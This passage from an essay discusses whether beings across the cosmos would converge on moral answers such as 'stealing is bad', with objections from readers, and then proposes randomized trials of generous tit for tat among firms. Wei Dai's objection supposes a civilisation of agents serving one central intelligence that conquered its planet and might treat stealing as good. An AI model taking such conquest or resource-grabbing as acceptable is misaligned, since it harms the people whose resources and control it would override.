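Even in the Paris example, the answer depends on who is guessing. A reader who had lived in Paris for most of his life thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. When he asked Google's Gemini model, the answer was the Eiffel Tower in English and the square in French. Critch welcomed the example. People belong to several populations at once, and he thinks much of the hard work of moral reasoning is balancing those populations' different answers.

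Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, raised a more serious difficulty. When he uses AI agents to write software, he constantly shuts some of them down and takes back their resources. He suggested that a whole civilisation might work this way, with countless agents serving one central intelligence, and might have conquered its planet. It might think stealing is good, because waiting for permission wastes resources, or it might never think about stealing. Dai concluded that the norm against stealing depends on features of our situation, such as our inability to give everyone the same goals.

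Critch asked how often Dai takes something from these agents. If Dai does so after most of the small pieces of text an agent produces, it would make more sense to treat the two as a single system, and nothing would cross a boundary. Dai thought this missed his main point, that other civilisations may not care about the question. Critch answered that his argument doesn't require them to care, because the wish to agree is part of the imagined game.

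That answer follows from the definition, but it makes the result less useful. If few beings care about a question, we learn little about how they behave from what they would say in an imaginary game. Dai's civilisation could also affect the result, because it could outvote many smaller civilisations if each of its countless agents counts as a member of the population.

Critch suggests a way to make the choice of population less arbitrary. One would start with any mixture of minds one considers general, ask what mixture each of those minds would consider general, average the mixtures they name, and repeat. He thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would be the answer at every stage.

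The result of this procedure depends heavily on the minds' own views, and it favours those least willing to include others. Suppose there are only traders and conquerors. Traders think a general population is 90% traders, and conquerors think it is 40% traders. If we start with half of each, the next mixture has 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% traders, and the one after that has 72.5%. The share settles at 80% wherever we start. But if conquerors think only conquerors count, the share of traders falls by a tenth each time and approaches zero.

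Another reader proposed that the cosmic answer about exploiting powerless beings would be "good". Critch doubted it, because most beings would want a kind of insurance in case they became powerless themselves, and would expect others to want it too. He was less sure of this than of the answer about stealing. The argument applies to anyone who might lose power, but not to those who are certain they won't.

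Another objection was that the Schelling answer to "should you follow your own morality or the cosmic answer?" is probably "your own". Critch found this reasonable and asks only that people treat cosmic answers as one consideration among others.

### Testing one rule in use

Researchers could easily test whether people on Earth agree on a Schelling answer by asking each participant whether stealing is good or bad and paying those who match the most common answer. But people can give the expected answer and act differently, as the example of premarital sex shows, so such a survey wouldn't show whether people follow a rule or benefit from it.

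Generous tit for tat would be easier to test in practice, because it is precise and its results are measurable. A first stage could use the method of the extortion experiments and have programs that follow the rule play against volunteers, with occasional mistakes.

The next stage would need real dealings, such as those among several thousand small firms that supply each other on credit. Paying on time would count as cooperating and paying late as defecting, and a lost invoice could cause an accidental defection. Researchers could randomly choose some firms and ask them to pay new partners on time, answer two out of three late payments by paying late themselves, and overlook the rest. The other firms would carry on as usual. After a few years, the researchers could compare the two groups' profits. They should choose this measure in advance, because a different measure of success can reverse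 a ranking, as it did for tit for tat.

The rule might work only while few firms follow it, so one comparison wouldn't be enough. The researchers could have 10% of firms follow it in some towns, 50% in others and 90% in the rest. They should also announce the rule in some of the towns, because a partner who knows that a firm overlooks a third of late payments may start paying late on purpose. Whether that is profitable depends on the costs of delay in that trade.

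If firms that used their own judgement did equally well everywhere, the rule would have added nothing. If the rule helped, the result would still apply mainly to firms that expect to keep trading with each other. Similar trials might be possible among neighbours or colleagues. But nobody can randomly assign half the world's governments a rule for responding to broken treaties, so testing a rule for states would have to rely on historical evidence, where it is much harder to separate the rule's effects from other influences.
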